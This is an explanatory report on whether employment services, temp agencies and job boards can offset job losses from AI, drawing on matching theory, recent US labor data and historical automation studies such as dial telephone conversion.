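# Can Labor Market Intermediaries Absorb Job Losses from AI?

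## What do labor market intermediaries do, and what would absorbing a job shock mean?

Labor market intermediaries are organizations that help workers and employers find each other. Public employment services are government bodies that register job seekers, advise them and refer them to vacancies. Temporary help agencies hire workers themselves and assign them to client firms. Job boards list vacancies and résumés, and freelance platforms connect clients with self-employed people for single projects. Layoff-support services coach people who are being laid off, and the employer or the state usually pays.

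Economists have studied labor market intermediaries for decades, mostly as a way to shorten ordinary spells of unemployment. AI poses a harder version of this problem. When an employer cuts jobs because software can do the work, the workers may have to move to another employer, occupation or town. Intermediaries already arrange such moves, but they can remedy some causes of unemployment and do little about others.

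### Why intermediaries exist

In the simplest textbook model of the labor market, every worker knows of every job, every employer can see how good each worker is, and nobody needs an intermediary. In the introduction to *Studies of Labor Market Intermediation*, the MIT economist David Autor (2009) explained intermediaries as a response to the ways real markets differ from this model. Information is costly, one side often knows more than the other, and people acting separately sometimes reach results that none of them wants. Autor argued that the problem an intermediary addresses largely determines whether workers and firms can choose not to use it.

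Job boards reduce the time and money that workers and employers spend searching for each other. Everyone would gain from a complete list of vacancies, but no single firm or worker would gain enough to compile one, so boards compile it and sell access. Joining is voluntary. Job seekers write their own résumés and have reason to flatter themselves, so employers discount what they read. Autor cited a 2004 study by Peter Kuhn and Mikal Skuterud, which found that Americans who looked for work online fared no better than similar people who did not, and perhaps worse. Boards also make it easier for employers to approach people who already have jobs, which may make it harder for unemployed people to get hired. This evidence comes from the web's early years, and recommendation software has changed job boards a good deal since.

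When employers cannot tell strong applicants from weak ones, they offer everyone less, and the strong applicants look elsewhere. Economists call this adverse selection, and the cure is mandatory disclosure. AlmaLaurea, an Italian service, gives employers the grades and class rank of nearly every graduate of its member universities. Autor reported a study that found that this reduced graduates' nonemployment by several percentage points, though it may well have hurt graduates near the bottom of their class. Employers and agencies can also hide information. Around 1900, some private employment agencies in the United States sent job seekers to distant places where no work existed. The public employment service began partly in response, when state governments opened free employment offices to compete with these agencies.

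Intermediaries need more power over participants to solve coordination problems. American hospitals competing for trainee gastroenterologists used to make offers earlier and earlier, with deadlines so short that candidates could not compare them. A central clearinghouse stopped this for some years, but participation was voluntary. In 1996 the number of trainees fell below the number of posts, and hospitals began to leave. The profession abandoned the clearinghouse in 2000.

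Temporary help agencies are unusual because both workers and firms join by choice. The agency pays once to find and screen a worker and spreads that cost over many assignments, charging a markup that Autor put at 40 to 60 percent of the worker's wage. He concluded that if these agencies greatly helped or harmed their users, they would be much more common or much rarer. This equilibrium argument can't replace measurement, and the average user's experience may be a poor guide to a laid-off accountant's. But it applies equally to freelance platforms, and it is a reason for modest expectations. Most intermediaries that a displaced worker will meet can offer information but can't compel anyone. Public employment services are a partial exception, because many countries require people to register with them to receive unemployment benefits.

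### Slow matching, mismatch and missing vacancies

Economists summarize the whole business of advertising, applying and interviewing in a matching function:

M = m(U, V)

U is the number of unemployed people looking for work, V is the number of vacancies, and M is the number of hires in a given period. The average job seeker's chance of finding work in that period, the job-finding rate, is M/U. *Looking into the Black Box* (Petrongolo and Pissarides, 2001) surveys estimates of how hires depend on U and V, and finds that in most of them, doubling both doubles hires. The job-finding rate then depends only on market tightness, V/U. The survey gives a plausible range of 0.5 to 0.7 for the elasticity of hires with respect to unemployment, so if the number of job seekers rises 10 percent and vacancies don't change, each job seeker's chance of finding work falls by roughly 3 to 5 percent.

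Employment agencies are part of the matching function m, so a better agency produces more hires from the same unemployment U and vacancies V. Petrongolo and Pissarides noted that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, was already recommending better job matching as the most cost-effective active labor market policy (a public program that helps people find work rather than paying them income support), although economists had done little formal work on it.

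The function helps to separate three causes of unemployment. Matching may be slow, so job seekers have not yet found the vacancies they could fill. Skills or locations may not match, as when the vacancies are for nurses in one city and the job seekers are paralegals in another. Or employers may be offering too few jobs.

A toy model in the same survey illustrates the difference. Each job seeker applies to one vacancy at random, and each vacancy with at least one applicant is filled. Some vacancies attract several applicants and others none, so U job seekers and V vacancies produce roughly V(1 − e^(−U/V)) hires. A perfect intermediary would send each applicant to a different vacancy until either applicants or vacancies ran out. The table shows the gain from that coordination.

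| Vacancies per job seeker | Hired per 100 job seekers, applying at random | Hired per 100, perfectly coordinated | Gain in hires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 | 100 | 58% |
| 1/2 | 43 | 50 | 16% |
| 1/3 | 32 | 33 | 5% |

Petrongolo and Pissarides considered this model too naive to fit real labor markets, and its percentages are not forecasts. But the basic pattern is hard to avoid. When jobs are scarce, almost every vacancy fills anyway, so better matching mostly changes who gets the job. Mismatch also reduces hiring. With one vacancy per job seeker, hires in the model fall from 63 to 39 per 100 job seekers if only half the applicants are suitable for any given job.

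Intermediaries can therefore act most directly on slow matching. They can reduce mismatch somewhat by pointing people to an occupation or a town they had not considered, but listing jobs does not give people the skills those jobs require. They can do very little about a shortage of vacancies, except that by making hiring cheaper they may lead employers to open jobs they would otherwise not fill. Temporary help agencies plausibly do this for very short jobs, where recruiting would cost the employer more than the work is worth.

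In one class of models that Petrongolo and Pissarides reviewed, job seekers soon look through all the existing vacancies and can then only wait for new ones. A better index of existing jobs would then be almost no help to someone six months into a search.

The internet made vacancies far easier to find, but unemployment did not fall in response. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a think tank, reported this criticism in a 2018 article on job-matching technologies, along with the complaint that online boards had multiplied applications per opening. The first criticism is strong evidence against expecting better matching alone to lower national unemployment. It is weaker evidence that matching does nothing, because two recessions reduced vacancies in the same period.

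Vacancy counts help show why unemployment rises. Weak demand raises unemployment and lowers vacancies, whereas worsening mismatch raises unemployment at any given level of vacancies. Petrongolo and Pissarides applied this test and judged that American employment had moved mostly with demand. US employers had about 7.7 million openings in October 2026, according to ABC News' *US job openings rose to 7.7 million in October* (2026). Irwin (2026) reported in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* that the openings rate was 4.6 percent, compared with a peak of 7.5 percent in March 2022 and a low of 4 percent in December 2025. Unemployment was a little over 4 percent for much of the year, so there was roughly one vacancy per unemployed person. Competition is stiffer than this ratio suggests because employed people apply for the same jobs.

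Totals can hide a problem in particular occupations, so economists also compare groups. At the Richmond Fed, Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), in *Aggregate or Structural?*, treated a fall in the rate of leaving unemployment across all groups as a sign of weak demand, and a widening gap between groups as a sign of structural change. They found that the rate had fallen most since July 2023 among workers with strong ties to the labor force in occupations highly exposed to AI, meaning that AI could perform or speed up many of their tasks. Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, also found larger declines among exposed workers. But highly exposed workers accounted for at most about a third of the total decline, and less exposed workers for roughly half, so help aimed only at people displaced by AI would miss most of the slowdown.

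### The arithmetic of unemployment

A short formula converts changes in hiring and layoffs into an unemployment rate. Suppose that each month a share s of employed people become unemployed (the separation rate) and a share f of unemployed people find work (the job-finding rate). If u is the unemployment rate, the monthly flow into unemployment is s(1 − u) and the flow out is f × u, both as shares of the labor force. Unemployment holds steady when the two are equal, which gives

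u = s / (s + f)

The formula makes two strong assumptions, that nobody enters or leaves the labor force and that all workers are alike. Even so, Shimer's *Reassessing the Ins and Outs of Unemployment* (2007) found a correlation of 0.99 between this ratio and the actual US unemployment rate in monthly data from 1948 to 2007. A version in the Chicago Fed's *A Closer Look at the "Low-Hire, Low-Fire" Labor Market* (2026) has tracked the official rate since 2018 with a correlation of 0.98. For February 2026, Trading Economics' *United States Chicago Fed Hiring Rate for Unemployed Workers* lists an inflow rate of 2.07 percent and an outflow rate of 45.42 percent. With these rates, the formula gives 4.4 percent, the same as the official figure.

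Suppose s is 1.5 percent and f is 30 percent a month, round numbers chosen for illustration. (The Chicago Fed outflow rate is higher partly because it also counts people who stop looking for work.) Unemployment then settles at 0.015 / 0.315, or 4.8 percent. If an intermediary raises the job-finding rate by 2 percent, from 30 to 30.6 percent, unemployment falls to 4.67 percent. In a labor force of 100 million, that means about 89,000 fewer people are out of work at any moment. If the job-finding rate instead drops from 30 to 25 percent, unemployment rises to 5.7 percent, which means about 900,000 more people are out of work. That increase is about ten times the reduction from the intermediary, and reversing it would take a 20 percent rise in the job-finding rate.

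Only the ratio of f to s matters here, so a 2 percent rise in separations would cancel the intermediary's whole contribution.

Intermediaries act on the job-finding rate, f, which has accounted for most of the change in US unemployment. Shimer attributed about three-quarters of the postwar fluctuations in unemployment to job finding and one-quarter to job loss. The Chicago Fed traced almost 80 percent of the rise since early 2023 to lower job finding. The San Francisco Fed's *Job-Finding Anomalies of the Current Expansion* (2026) also describes three years of decline in job finding. It is less clear whether intermediaries can reverse that decline, since much of it seems to come from weak hiring, which they are poorly suited to address.

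### What counts as absorbing a shock

Agencies' own statistics usually count placements, which are a poor measure of how much the agencies help. At a job-finding rate of 30 percent a month, about 88 percent of unemployed people find work within six months without help, so an agency could enroll 1,000 of them, do nothing, and report about 880 placements.

Placement counts also don't show what sort of job people get. In *Nearly two-thirds of long-tenured displaced workers were reemployed in January 2026* (2026), the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) counted 3.3 million people who, between 2023 and 2025, lost jobs they had held for at least three years because the employer closed or moved, lacked work or abolished the position. By January 2026, 66.1 percent were working, 18.3 percent were unemployed and 15.7 percent had left the labor force. Among those who had lost full-time jobs and found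 new ones, only about 49 percent earned as much as before, down from about 62 percent two years earlier, according to Distribution Strategy's *Manufacturing Worker Displacement Jumps, Raising Demand Questions for Distributors*. These figures also don't fit the formula's assumption that workers are identical. If 30 percent of searchers found work each month, fewer than 2 in 100 would still be searching after a year. A third of the BLS group were without work, far more than the formula implies, even allowing for those who had lost their jobs only recently or had retired.

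By a stricter definition, an intermediary absorbs part of a job shock if, compared with what would have happened without it, displaced people spend less time out of work and earn closer to their old pay in their next job, and total employment is higher. Time out of work has to include the months of people who give up looking, because the unemployment rate falls when they stop, and that can be mistaken for success. Total employment matters because a job seeker who gets help may take a job that another would have had, which is called crowding out.

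### How experiments isolate an effect

Nobody can observe how people who used a service would have fared without it, and comparing them with non-users is a bad substitute because people choose whether to use it. In a study of Portugal in Autor's volume, René Böheim and Ana Rute Cardoso found that temporary agency workers earned about 10 percent less than similar workers whom firms had hired directly. Once Böheim and Cardoso allowed for fixed differences between individuals, the gap disappeared or reversed, because lower earners had been more likely to take agency jobs.

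A randomized experiment removes this problem by using a lottery to choose who is offered the service. With enough people, those who get the offer and those who don't are alike on average in skill, motivation and every other trait, recorded or not. Any later difference between the groups that is larger than chance would produce is the effect of the offer.

Researchers often cannot force people to use a service or bar them from it, so they randomize who is invited to use it. This is called an encouragement design. Suppose 10,000 job seekers receive an email about a new advice tool and another 10,000 do not. In the invited group, 40 percent use the tool, against 10 percent in the other group. Six months later, 52 percent of the invited group are working, against 50.5 percent of the other group. The invitation therefore raised use by 30 percentage points and employment by 1.5 points. Dividing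 1.5 by 0.30 gives 5 points, the estimated effect of the tool on the employment of people who used it because of the invitation. This estimate does not cover people who would have used the tool anyway or who ignored the email.

The division is valid only under three conditions. The email must affect employment only by getting people to use the tool, so it can't also raise morale in a way that helps them find work. It must not discourage anyone from using the tool. And the invited group's success must not make it harder for uninvited people to find work. Crowding out violates this last condition, which an ordinary randomized experiment also requires.

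The estimate in this example is also imprecise, with a margin of error of about 4.6 points either way on the 5-point effect, even with 20,000 people. Detecting the 2 percent improvement in job finding from the earlier arithmetic, a change from 30 to 30.6 percent in a month, would take roughly 90,000 people in each group at the usual standards of confidence. If an invitation raised use by only 30 percentage points, it would take around a million in each group. Few organizations other than large job platforms and national employment services have that many job seekers to randomize.

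## How is AI affecting jobs and hiring, and which workers need new work?

As of late 2026, AI has not caused mass layoffs in the United States, but it has probably made some kinds of work harder to find. Employers are hiring fewer people in their early twenties for jobs that AI can partly do, and unemployed people from those occupations take longer to get back to work. Economists still disagree about how much of this AI has caused, and nearly all the detailed evidence is American.

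### Slower hiring, few extra layoffs

Ahn and Carollo, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, tracked workers using the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey of about 60,000 households. The survey records unemployed people's last occupation, so the economists could calculate job-finding and separation rates for occupations with different degrees of AI exposure.

Ahn and Carollo measured exposure with scores that OpenAI researchers and colleagues built in 2023 using GPT-4. A task counts as exposed if a large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, would at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality. Software developers score 87 percent and janitors zero. These scores don't show whether anyone uses AI, so Ahn and Carollo also measured adoption by the share of an industry's job ads that ask for AI or machine-learning skills. This proxy is rough, since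 an ad may mention AI only because the employer screens applicants with it, but it tracks a Census Bureau survey of firms' actual use fairly well.

The table below shows their results by exposure. The monthly rates are averages from 2012 to May 2026, and the last column gives the change since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

| Tasks exposed to AI | Typical jobs | Share of labor force | Monthly separation rate | Monthly job-finding rate | Rise in unemployment rate |
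|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25% | Cooks, janitors, construction laborers | 34% | 2.0% | 27.7% | 0.4 points |
| 25–50% | Truck drivers, nurses, teachers | 43% | 0.9% | 27.3% | 0.4 points |
| 50–75% | Accountants, receptionists, customer service staff | 19% | 0.8% | 24.0% | 0.6 points |
| Over 75% | Software developers, bookkeepers, data entry clerks | 4% | 0.8% | 24.4% | 1.4 points |

Software developers and bookkeepers are still less likely to be unemployed than cooks, because they seldom lose their jobs. But their unemployment rate has risen more than three times as much as that of cooks, although workers like them usually suffer less in a downturn. Most of the rise came from slower job finding. Their separation rate also rose, but by much less.

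Among highly exposed workers, job finding fell further in industries that use a lot of AI than in those that use little. AI is therefore a more likely cause than a general problem with office work, although industries that adopt AI early, such as software, differ from the rest in other ways. Highly exposed workers who kept their jobs also changed employers less often and reported more changes in their tasks. Firms seem to be rearranging work among their existing staff. Ahn and Carollo cite a New York Fed survey in which firms were more likely to retrain exposed workers than to lay them off.

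The current pattern looks different from an ordinary recession. The San Francisco Fed found that among unemployed people, the fall in job finding was pronounced for college graduates and people of prime working age. Borovičková and Macaluso found that the harm was concentrated among workers strongly attached to the labor market, whereas a typical recession mainly hurts people who move in and out of work. They saw a similar gap open between more and less exposed workers only once before, in the early 2000s as personal computers spread, and they describe it as brief.

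### A small rise in the natural rate of unemployment

Ahn and Carollo estimated that the natural rate of unemployment, the rate that would remain without the ups and downs of the business cycle, has risen by about 0.2 percentage points since late 2022. Actual unemployment rose by 0.7 points between November 2022 and May 2026.

They reached the figure by splitting the labor force into four groups, according to whether exposure and adoption were above or below average. For each group, they broke the monthly separation rate (s) and job-finding rate (f) into a slow trend, a cycle and noise. They then put the trend rates into the formula s / (s + f) and averaged the results across groups. To measure how much each group contributed to the rise, they held groups at their December 2022 levels and recalculated. Highly exposed workers accounted for about 0.17 points of the rise, most of it from industries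 with high adoption.

As a check, they used a theory of mismatch in which structural unemployment rises as job seekers' chances of being hired become more unequal. This method gave an increase of 0.09 to 0.14 points, depending on how strongly hires respond to vacancies.

The margins of error are wide, and Ahn and Carollo present a higher natural rate as a risk. Their trend estimate depends on the assumption that cycles last three years. Hiring has been weak for longer than that, so the estimated trend may include part of a long but temporary slump. For the mismatch estimate, they estimated how exposure and adoption relate to job finding only once, using data from 2023 onward, and applied that relationship to every year. The predicted inequality therefore grows largely because adoption became more uneven across industries, which is weaker evidence than an observed divergence in hiring.

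Some of the damage may be reversing. In the first half of 2026, job finding recovered somewhat among AI-exposed workers in high-adoption industries, and so did vacancies per job seeker.

### Fewer openings for young workers

The best-known evidence on young workers is *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses ADP payroll records on 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month and sorts occupations into fifths by exposure to AI. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grew about 10 percent in the other three. Their employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19 percent below where it would be had it kept pace with the other jobs (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15 percent a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

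Employment of young workers in the most AI-exposed jobs fell behind that in the least exposed because firms hired fewer of them, not because of layoffs. Separation rates for young workers fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study by Hyman and colleagues that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates in California.

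The losses were in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where they mostly use it to help with their own work. One possible reason is that a language model can supply knowledge from textbooks and manuals, which is much of what a new graduate offers, more easily than judgment learned on the job.

*You're (not) Hired*, by Tucker (2026) at the Census Bureau, found a similar decline in government employment records. Employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell 12 percent over ten quarters in the most exposed combinations of industry and state, after allowing for other factors. The hiring rate, which is hires divided by employment, had mostly recovered by early 2025, but this was because employment had shrunk.

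The employment rate of 18- to 24-year-olds fell by more than 2 percentage points between April 2023 and December 2025, mostly because more of them were looking for work without finding it, according to St. Louis Fed research reported by Higher Ed Dive, a news site on colleges. A policy brief from SIEPR, a Stanford economics institute, reports similar effects on young workers exposed to AI in the United Kingdom, so the pattern may not be limited to the United States.

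### Is AI the cause?

In 2025 the Budget Lab at Yale and the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, each found no relationship between AI exposure and recent changes in employment or unemployment. These results are partly consistent with the payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which also found no widespread job loss. Total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew about 4 percent from late 2022 to mid-2026, compared with 6 percent overall. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the study's sample, so a steep fall in their employment has little effect on the total.

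Rising interest rates appear to explain at most part of the relative decline in early-career employment in AI-exposed occupations. The two effects are hard to separate because ChatGPT appeared while the Federal Reserve was raising rates steeply, which also discourages hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a difference of about 18 points in young workers' employment growth between the most and least exposed occupations. The gap did not change when they accounted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, and it kept widening long after rates peaked. Tucker estimated that monetary policy could account for up to a quarter of the relative decline.

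Education is a more serious alternative explanation. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the 18-point difference halved to 9 and was no longer clearly distinguishable from zero. Jobs exposed to AI tend to be graduate jobs, so this adjustment may remove part of AI's own effect. The smaller difference may also mean that something other than AI has hurt graduates.

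Occupations more and less exposed to AI had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. Tucker found that hiring dropped as soon as ChatGPT came out. That timing is a little hard to attribute to AI, since few firms could have reorganized their work within a few months. Perhaps firms stopped hiring in anticipation of AI's effects.

The payroll data also overrepresent large firms and include only firms that stayed in the data throughout, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen add in their summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), that estimates accounting for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to how they set up the calculation. AI probably caused some of the decline, but nobody has a good estimate of how much.

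The cause of job losses matters to intermediaries because it affects what kind of work job seekers should look for. Jobs lost to high interest rates should return when rates fall, so job seekers may do best to keep applying for the same kind of work. But if AI has permanently reduced entry-level hiring in a field, job seekers will need help finding work in another.

### Layoffs blamed on AI

Layoff announcements get more attention than hiring statistics but are a poor guide to AI's effect on jobs. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) gives the monthly tally kept by Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that sells layoff support to employers. US employers announced 692,510 job cuts from January through November 2026, 41 percent fewer than in the same months of 2025. They blamed AI for 142,393 of these, or 21 percent, according to the Chinese financial site CFi.CN (*11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临*,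 2026). That was 160 percent more than a year earlier.

The tally records the reasons employers give for job cuts. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) notes that the tally does not independently measure what drove each cut, and quotes an economist at the data firm Lightcast who sees no mass replacement of workers in the labor data. An employer with falling sales may prefer to cite AI, while one worried about its reputation may avoid mentioning it.

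The monthly figures also vary widely. Employers attributed about 1,300 cuts to AI in October and 20,992 in November. Technology firms dominated earlier announcements, but Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) reports that the firms blaming AI in November included insurers and makers of consumer products. Some plans extend years ahead. Blumenfeld writes that Procter & Gamble intends to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030. A count of announcements doesn't show whether employers carried out the cuts or later rehired some of the people.

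Even at face value, the job cuts blamed on AI are a small share of job losses. CFi.CN puts them at 214,218 since Challenger began tracking them in 2023, so about 72,000 came before 2026. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026), 7.4 million people reported losing jobs to closures, lack of work or abolished positions between 2023 and 2025. The two sources count different things, but 72,000 is about 1 percent of 7.4 million.

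### Which workers can move

Of the 7.4 million displaced workers, 3.3 million had held their jobs for at least three years, and about two-thirds of those were working again by January 2026. The figures for this group cover every cause of displacement, and interviewers did not ask about AI.

Job cuts due to AI would mostly be counted as abolished positions, which accounted for 44.4 percent of displaced workers. Of the people who lost jobs this way, 63.8 percent were back at work, compared with 70.1 percent of those whose workplace had closed or moved. Professional jobs offered no obvious protection, since the Bureau of Labor Statistics found that 65.3 percent of displaced managers and professionals had new jobs, almost the same share as among service workers. In professional and technical services, 31 percent were still unemployed, against 18.3 percent overall. Yet the information industry,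 which is also heavily exposed to AI, had one of the better reemployment rates, at 76.8 percent. Age mattered more than occupation, with about 73 percent of displaced people aged 25 to 54 back at work, against 57 percent of those aged 55 to 64.

In *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, Manning and Aguirre (2026) scored occupations by how well their workers could adjust to losing a job. Ahn and Carollo summarize the result as showing that many highly exposed workers also have a high capacity to adapt. This is some comfort, particularly for well-paid professionals. But each score describes a whole occupation, and people within one can differ a great deal. The ability to adjust also won't produce a job if employers in the field have stopped hiring. And the most exposed group includes file clerks and data entry clerks as well as software developers, and the clerks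 may have much less to fall back on.

### People whom layoff programs miss

A laid-off accountant may get coaching from the old employer or advice from the public employment service. When an accounting firm hires four graduates instead of ten, the six who miss out have no former employer to pay for help, usually have no benefits to claim, and aren't counted as displaced workers. Freelancers who lose clients to AI aren't counted either, because the survey of displaced workers excludes self-employed people. A bookkeeper returning to work after several years of caring for a parent would be in much the same position as the graduates.

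The unemployment rate rose 0.7 percentage points between November 2022 and May 2026. Ahn and Carollo attribute about 0.2 points of that rise to people with no previous occupation recorded in the survey, almost all of them new entrants to the labor force. Without an occupation they have no exposure score, so it isn't possible to say how many of them AI has affected.

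## What happened to workers displaced by earlier automation?

In earlier waves of automation, the people who already held the automated jobs suffered most. Many lost income for years, and older workers usually lost more than younger ones. Young people who would otherwise have gone into the same jobs mostly found other work, except where few employers were hiring. Economists have not measured what effect intermediaries had in these episodes, but the losses had several causes, and better matching could have addressed only some of them.

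### Losses after mass layoffs

Losing a job is costly whatever the reason, so the harm from automation should be measured against the losses of displaced workers in general. The usual baseline comes from Pennsylvania. *Long-term earnings losses of high-seniority displaced workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) followed the quarterly earnings of 5 percent of the state's workers from 1974 to 1986. It compared workers who kept the same employer throughout with those who had spent at least six years with a firm and left it between 1980 and 1986, when its workforce had shrunk at least 30 percent from its late-1970s peak.

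Comparing displaced workers' earnings only before and after they lost their jobs can miss more than half of the loss. Workers who lost their jobs in the last quarter of 1981 had averaged $21,868 a year from 1974 to 1979, in 1987 dollars. In 1986 they earned $19,759, a drop of about $2,100. Over the same years, the pay of workers who kept their jobs rose by about $3,100. The displaced workers were therefore earning about $5,200 a year less than they probably would have otherwise, a loss equal to 24 percent of their old earnings.

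For the whole sample, the earnings loss five years after separation was about 25 percent. An earlier version of the study, *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan 1992), found little sign of recovery after the third year. It also found that earnings began to slip about three years before workers left their jobs, so a study that uses the final year's pay as its baseline understates the loss.

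This baseline is biased in both directions. Jacobson and colleagues dropped the quarter of departing workers who never again earned wages in Pennsylvania, because some had moved away or become self-employed. Others were probably unemployed, and keeping the whole group would have raised the estimated loss by about 15 percentage points. But workers with this much seniority made up only about 18 percent of displaced workers nationally, and they had more to lose than most. People who left firms that weren't shrinking caught up within three to five years, though many had probably quit by choice.

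The Bureau of Labor Statistics recently found that about half of reemployed long-tenured displaced workers earn less than before. This finding compares only their pay before and after displacement, so it leaves out the raises they would have received if they had stayed in their old jobs.

### Telephone operators

Mass layoffs have many causes, but the mechanization of American telephone exchanges shows the effect of one machine on one occupation. In 1920 operators connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard, and about 4 percent of young, white, American-born working women did this job. AT&T, the main telephone company, was the country's largest employer. Dial telephones let callers connect local calls themselves. Between 1920 and 1940, telephone companies mechanized exchanges that served more than half of the network, usually converting a small or medium-sized city all at once.

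Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, relied on the fact that similar cities converted to dial telephone service years apart. They dated the conversions from company archives and thousands of newspaper articles. They then compared 261 cities that converted by 1940 with about 2,600 that did not, adjusting for population because larger cities tended to convert first.

Feigenbaum and Gross studied two groups of women. The first was women already working as telephone operators. Most women changed their names when they married, which makes them hard to trace between censuses, so Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees from a genealogy website to follow about 27,000 operators for ten years. They compared these operators with similar working women in the same neighborhoods and with operators in cities that had not converted. The second group was women aged 16 to 25 in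 each later census, most of whom were too young to have been operators before the conversion.

| Effect of conversion to dial | Operators already in the job, ten years later | Young women in later censuses |
|---|---|---|
| Working as a telephone operator | 8 points less likely | Number of young operators fell 50–80% |
| Working at all | About 4 points less likely; about 7 points if aged 26 or older at the start | No detectable change |
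| Typical pay of their occupation | About 5% lower | About 1% lower |

Older operators did worst. Among women aged 26 and over, more than half of those who lost telephone work to the machines were not working a decade later. The averages for younger operators look milder partly because many of them would have left work to marry anyway. The pay figures use women's median earnings in each occupation in 1940, so they don't capture any pay cut within an occupation.

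In censuses taken after a conversion, the share of working young women who were operators fell by 1.5 percentage points. The share in restaurant work rose by 0.8 points and the share working as typists and secretaries by 0.5 points. Most of the extra secretarial jobs were in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross think employers found new uses for workers whom the telephone company no longer hired, such as when doctors hired stenographers to write up patient notes.

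The finding that overall employment held up is imprecise. The estimated change is close to zero, with a margin of error of roughly 0.8 percentage points either way, and the lost operator jobs had employed about 0.7 percent of all young women. The data can therefore barely rule out that every lost job left one more woman out of work. The matching growth in other occupations is better evidence that the labor market adjusted. Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign that these women crowded out other groups or pushed wages down, but their wage data are too limited to rule out a change of 10 percent.

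The adjustment also failed in some places. Employment fell after conversions in the cities hit hardest by the Great Depression, and job losses also tended to outweigh gains in manufacturing cities, where there was less office work for young women.

### Dutch firms that automated

Firms more often buy equipment that does part of their staff's work than technology abolishes a whole occupation at once. Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2025), in *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?*, combined data on individual Dutch workers with data on each firm's automation spending from 2000 to 2016. Firms tend to automate in bursts, so the economists could date each burst and compare what happened to the firm's existing workers with what happened to workers at firms that were not automating at the time. The data covered 36,490 firms and about 5 million workers, according to Gizmodo's *The Trickle-Down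 Disaster of Automation*.

After a burst of automation at their firm, workers were more likely to leave. Over five years they lost wages worth 9 percent of one year's earnings, or about a month's pay, mainly because they worked fewer days. The 2019 draft, *Automatic Reaction*, reported little change in wage rates and found that benefits made up only part of the loss. Older workers and workers at small firms lost more.

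The loss of a month's pay is an average over everyone who worked at the firm when it automated, including people who stayed and lost nothing. If, say, one in ten workers left because of the new machines and bore the entire loss, each of them would have lost about 90 percent of a year's pay over the five years. The Pennsylvania figures cover only people who left, so the two studies aren't directly comparable. Even so, Bessen and colleagues concluded that automation displaces far fewer workers than mass layoffs do, and more gradually.

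*Firm-Level Automation* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2020) found that automating firms added jobs faster than firms that did not automate, although their job growth slowed markedly around the time of the investment. The pattern was similar inside and outside manufacturing. Some workers may therefore have left firms that were still hiring for other roles.

### When the old occupation changes

A layoff can reduce a worker's earnings more if the occupation has changed since the worker last looked for a job. Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, measured technological change in each occupation from the skills that employers asked for in nearly all online job ads. They estimate that technological change accounts for 45 percent of the fall in earnings after job loss. New jobs in the old occupation require skills that some displaced workers lack,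 so these workers move to occupations that still use the skills they have but pay less. In an interview of the same title published by the Stone Centre, a research center, they add that the result comes from people who left the occupations most exposed to technological change.

Forty-five percent of the Pennsylvania loss of $5,200 a year would be about $2,300. The samples differ, so this is only a rough indication of scale.

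The estimate does not mean that technology caused 45 percent of layoffs. A bookkeeper may lose her job because her employer went bankrupt, then find that other firms now want bookkeepers who know software she has never used. AI could therefore increase workers' losses from layoffs it did not cause. Job ads may also overstate what employers require. Where they do, an agency could recover some of the loss by persuading an employer to interview someone without the listed skill.

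### What intermediaries did

Telephone companies asked local businesses to help find work for displaced operators, much as a layoff-support service would today. In a survey that the US Women's Bureau published in 1933, 51 of 78 displaced operators in two cities were working a year after losing their jobs. The telephone company had taken back 18 of them, some at exchanges in other cities. The rest worked in shops, offices, factories and private switchboards, among other places, and many had spent time unemployed and then earned less. The survey had no comparison group, and nobody knows how many of the 51 found work because of the companies' requests.

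The census data that Feigenbaum and Gross used don't show how anyone found work. Neither do the Pennsylvania records, which contain little about each worker beyond sex, year of birth, employer and earnings. Bessen and colleagues measured the benefits that workers received but did not estimate how employment services affected them. Braxton and Taska used online job ads to measure skills, and their estimate doesn't show whether job boards shortened anyone's search. All four studies therefore show how workers fared with the help available at the time, but not how much that help reduced their losses or how much further additional help would have reduced them.

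### Which losses could better matching reduce?

The studies point to four ways in which displaced workers lose money. They overlap, so their shares don't add up to a total.

Intermediaries are best placed to reduce the earnings that workers lose while out of work. Time out of work explains most of the Dutch losses, and a service that found those workers suitable vacancies sooner could have recovered much of that money. It mattered much less in Pennsylvania. After the first year, displaced workers there were almost as likely as expected to have some earnings in a given quarter, although this is partly because the sample left out people who never returned to work. For example, a worker on $22,000 a year who spends six months unemployed and then takes a job paying $5,200 less would lose $11,000 during the search and $52,000 over ten years of lower pay. Halving the search would save $5,500, less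 than a tenth of the $63,000 total.

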